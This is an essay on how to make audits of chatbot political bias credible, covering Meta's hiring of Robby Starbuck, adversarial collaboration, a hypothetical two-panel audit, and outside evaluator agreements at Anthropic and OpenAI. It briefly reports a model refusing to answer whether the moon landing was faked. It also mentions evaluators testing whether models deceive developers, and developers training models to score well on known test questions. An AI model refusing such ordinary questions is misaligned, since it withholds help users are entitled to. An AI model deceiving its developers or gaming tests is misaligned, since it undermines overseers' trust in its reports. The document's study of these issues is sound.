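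### Hiring a critic

Meta brought in Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist from the camp that distrusted it, but only after he had sued the company. Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. Duffy, in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*, reports that he accused Meta of defamation in April 2025 because its chatbot had repeatedly and falsely told users that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August, and according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, Starbuck agreed to work with Meta's product policy team on reducing political bias and made-up information.

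On a favourable reading, Meta gained an adviser with a strong motive to find errors its own staff had missed. The chatbot had made a serious false statement about him, and people of any party should want Meta to fix that. Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles* notes that Meta had also said AI systems have historically leaned left on contentious topics. It therefore made some sense to ask a conservative where the lean was. Other conservatives might believe him if he later said the chatbot had become fair.

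Critics saw Meta as letting an opponent of the people bias often harms define what bias is. Wells's *Meta hires anti-LGBTQ+, right wing campaigner Robby Starbuck* emphasised Starbuck's campaigns against LGBTQ people and diversity policies. EDGE Media Network's *Meta Appoints Anti-DEI Figure Robby Starbuck as AI Bias Advisor* raised concerns about how Meta would now define and detect bias.

Both readings are plausible, and the public has little evidence to decide between them. According to a joint statement quoted in People of Color in Tech's *Meta Appoints Anti-DEI And Anti-LGBTQ+ Conspiracy Theorist As AI Bias Advisor* (2025), Meta had made "tremendous strides" in accuracy and in reducing political bias since it began talking to Starbuck. Readers can't tell from this what Meta changed. Starbuck declined to tell CNBC whether Meta had paid him as part of the settlement.

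Starbuck's appointment as an adviser would have been easier to defend if Meta had also appointed a critic from the left, disclosed both advisers' pay, and published their recommendations with its replies. Liberals could then have seen whether Starbuck had asked Meta to correct false statements about conservatives or to leave out accurate information about discrimination.

### Agreeing on the test first

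In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and say beforehand what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, used it to resolve a dispute over his own work. He and a co-author had found that everyday happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off among the least happy, so both earlier findings were partly right.

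No study of political slant in chatbots seems to have been designed jointly by groups from opposing sides. A conservative think tank and a civil rights group could start one by agreeing on the model version, the questions, the instructions and the scoring rule. They would publish the plan before anyone saw an answer, so that neither could accuse the other of choosing the conditions to suit the result. A sceptic could make that accusation about the re-run of the Washington Post's test.

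Kahneman and Killingsworth both had professional reasons to get the answer right, whereas a campaign group may lose donors if it admits that a chatbot is fair. The two sides might also agree only on bland questions that no model gets wrong. To avoid this, each side could choose half the questions and write them in its own words. That would also help reveal whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit whoever seems to be asking.

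Fixed question sets let auditors compare a model with its predecessor, but a developer can train a model to do well on questions the developer has seen. Auditors could publish half the questions in advance and keep the rest sealed until the test is over, then publish those too and write new ones for the next test. The developer couldn't prepare for the sealed half, and outsiders could still check every question afterwards.

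### An illustrative audit

The following hypothetical audit shows how results would look when graders disagree. An auditor asks one chatbot 100 political questions. A panel of liberals and a panel of conservatives separately rate each answer as left-leaning, balanced or right-leaning by majority vote.

| | Conservatives: leans left | Conservatives: balanced | Conservatives: leans right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
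| Liberals: leans left | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Liberals: balanced | 22 | 50 | 1 | 73 |
| Liberals: leans right | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 39 | 56 | 5 | 100 |

The conservative panel found 39 left-leaning answers and 5 right-leaning ones, a net left lean of 34 points. The liberal panel found 14 and 13, a net left lean of 1 point. Averaging the two gives 17.5 points, which is far from what either panel found.

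It is more useful to report that the panels agreed that 12 answers lean left, 4 lean right and 50 are balanced, and disagreed about 34. If the conservative group had predicted that the panels would agree on at least 25 left-leaning answers, and the civil rights group had predicted at most 10, both would have been wrong, though the civil rights group by only two.

The company can start with the 16 answers that both panels consider slanted. Critics would struggle to call these corrections partisan, because even graders from the side a correction disfavours had judged the original answer slanted. But an answer can seem slanted to everyone and still be accurate, so the auditor should check the facts before the company changes anything.

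The largest disputed group is the 22 answers that conservatives thought left-leaning and liberals thought balanced. Suppose 8 of them depend on a fact, such as who pays for a tariff, and the auditor finds 7 accurate and 1 wrong. The company should correct the wrong one and leave the other 7 unchanged. The remaining 14 depend on emphasis or values, so fact-checking can't settle them. The auditor can publish them with each panel's reasons so readers can judge for themselves.

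Another pair of panels might give somewhat different numbers, so the auditor should repeat the grading with new people before treating a small change as progress.

### What independence requires

An auditor also needs access to the system and freedom to publish unwelcome results. Agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside evaluators in late 2026 show how such terms work in practice. These evaluators test safety, for instance whether a model deceives its developers, but an auditor of political bias would face many of the same problems.

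In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what it expects of evaluators, including expertise and independence. To count as independent, they can't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

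The right to comment on redactions soon proved useful. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, under terms that let the company redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. But METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can tell how much was withheld.

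On 16 November, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests. The evaluators publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

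OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

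Limits on access can also make a reassuring result meaningless. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work. Without that right, readers might have mistaken a failure to find problems for proof that there were none.

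Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made a more basic objection before Anthropic published its terms. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. A company that can end an audit at will can pressure the auditor without using a veto. A fixed-term contract would help, as would paying the auditor from a fund that several companies support.

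Some of this is easier for political audits because the public can already see a chatbot's answers, so a company has little reason to redact the questions, answers or grades. Auditors would need confidential access mainly to system prompts, fine-tuning records and samples of real conversations, with users' identities removed. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests are especially valuable in political audits because a conservative or liberal group that distrusts the auditor can rerun them.

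Political independence is harder to arrange than financial independence. An auditing team could own no shares in OpenAI and still consist entirely of Democrats. Teams could include people from both sides and disclose their members' political donations and past work for parties, much as METR disclosed its social ties.

### Rules that leave the result open

Regulators can require companies to disclose how they test for bias without dictating the results, as New York's hiring law and the federal order on "woke AI" partly do. Requiring disclosure carries less constitutional risk than regulating a chatbot's answers. Fisher and colleagues warn that American law protects companies' speech as well as individuals', so a rule about what a chatbot must say could violate the First Amendment. Disclosure rules still carry some legal risk. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a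 California law that required platforms to report how they moderated some kinds of content.

Voluntary disclosure leaves gaps that a rule could fill. OpenAI publishes its principles, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found that it had not disclosed its main sources of public training data. A rule could require every large developer to publish the same items in the same format, including the results of at least one outside test, rather than send them only to an agency. It should also leave companies less room than New York's law does to decide that they are exempt.

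Bipartisan appointment could make a regulator more credible to whichever party is out of power. The Federal Election Commission, for example, has six seats. No party can hold more than three, and most important decisions require four votes. Neither party can use the commission against the other on its own, but the commission has often deadlocked. An AI regulator with this structure could have a rule that, after a tied vote, it publishes both opinions and does not penalize the company.

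Reserving seats for both parties also offers little protection if a president can remove the members, as Trump did in March 2025 when he dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. And because party appointees represent their parties, they may leave out independents and people mainly concerned about disability or language.

An appeal gives people a way to challenge a decision without rejecting the whole system. A company accused of political slant could ask to see the test's questions, answers and scoring, and to have them reviewed by people who took no part in the test. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool could ask for human review, as Colorado's new law will allow. Tyler's work on fair procedures suggests that an appeal may help even some people who lose.

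Appeals work badly when only large companies can afford them, and they can be used to delay every correction. Short deadlines and free appeals for individuals would reduce both problems. A regulator could also publish how often complaints from each side succeed, though unequal success rates wouldn't by themselves prove bias, just as unequal suspension rates on social media don't.

### False balance and settled facts

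Every measure that seeks approval from both camps risks encouraging false balance, which means presenting a weak claim as though it had as much support as a strong one. If conservatives think an accurate answer about climate change leans left, or progressives dislike an accurate answer about rent control, a company can please them by making the answer vaguer. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that presenting opposing views equally can mislead people about how credible each view is.

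Asking for objectivity doesn't always have this effect. Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on principles from the public, who had asked for an unbiased chatbot, with one trained on Anthropic's principles. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the first model explained why scientists are sure it was real, while the second refused to answer.

That example is easy because neither party disputes the moon landing. When a party does dispute a well-supported finding, auditors should put accuracy first and accept that some people will trust them less. Auditors can limit this loss of trust by separating the factual part of a question from the rest. A chatbot can state that human activity is warming the climate and still give several views on whether a carbon tax is the right response.

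### Vetoes and token seats

Giving both camps a say can reward a camp that refuses to be satisfied. A panel from one camp could make any chatbot fail by calling every answer biased, much as one camp can block a Community Note. A company that kept adjusting its model to please that panel would move the model steadily towards that camp's side.

One remedy is to publish the verdicts of both the conservative and liberal panels, while the company still decides what to change and explains why. Auditors can also test both panels by mixing in answers whose slant is already known. For example, if a conservative panel says that an article by a conservative think tank leans left, readers have reason to discount its other verdicts.

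The opposite danger is that a company appoints critics as advisers, ignores them and uses their names to reassure the public. Outsiders can't rule this out if the advisers work in private, as with Starbuck. Advisers with some real power would have the right to see test results, publish a dissent and keep their position afterwards. If a company refused those terms, the public would have good reason to doubt the appointment.

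### Who pays for the credibility

The most serious objection is that companies may win one camp's trust in ways that harm people who suffer discrimination. For example, a bank might check whether its software wrongly refuses loans to women, then stop because a conservative adviser calls the checks ideological. Conservatives might then think better of the bank, but the women would still be without loans.

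A panel balanced between the parties can still leave out small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have, on average, fewer than one member on a panel of 30. Representatives of both parties could then agree on a standard that serves that group badly, and their agreement would make the standard look fair.

Companies and regulators should audit political slant and group disparities separately. Graders from both camps can reasonably judge whether a chatbot's answer on abortion is balanced, but they shouldn't be able to vote to drop a test of whether a hiring tool misjudges disabled applicants. Laws against discrimination should set a minimum that no panel can waive. People from the affected groups should help design the disparity tests, because they are more likely to know which mistakes to look for.

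Trade-offs remain when one correction affects both audits, as with Gemini's pictures of people. But the two goals don't always compete, and didn't in the model trained on the public's principles. A company could begin with corrections that reduce wrongful refusals for one group without increasing them for another, and publish the error rates before and after each correction.
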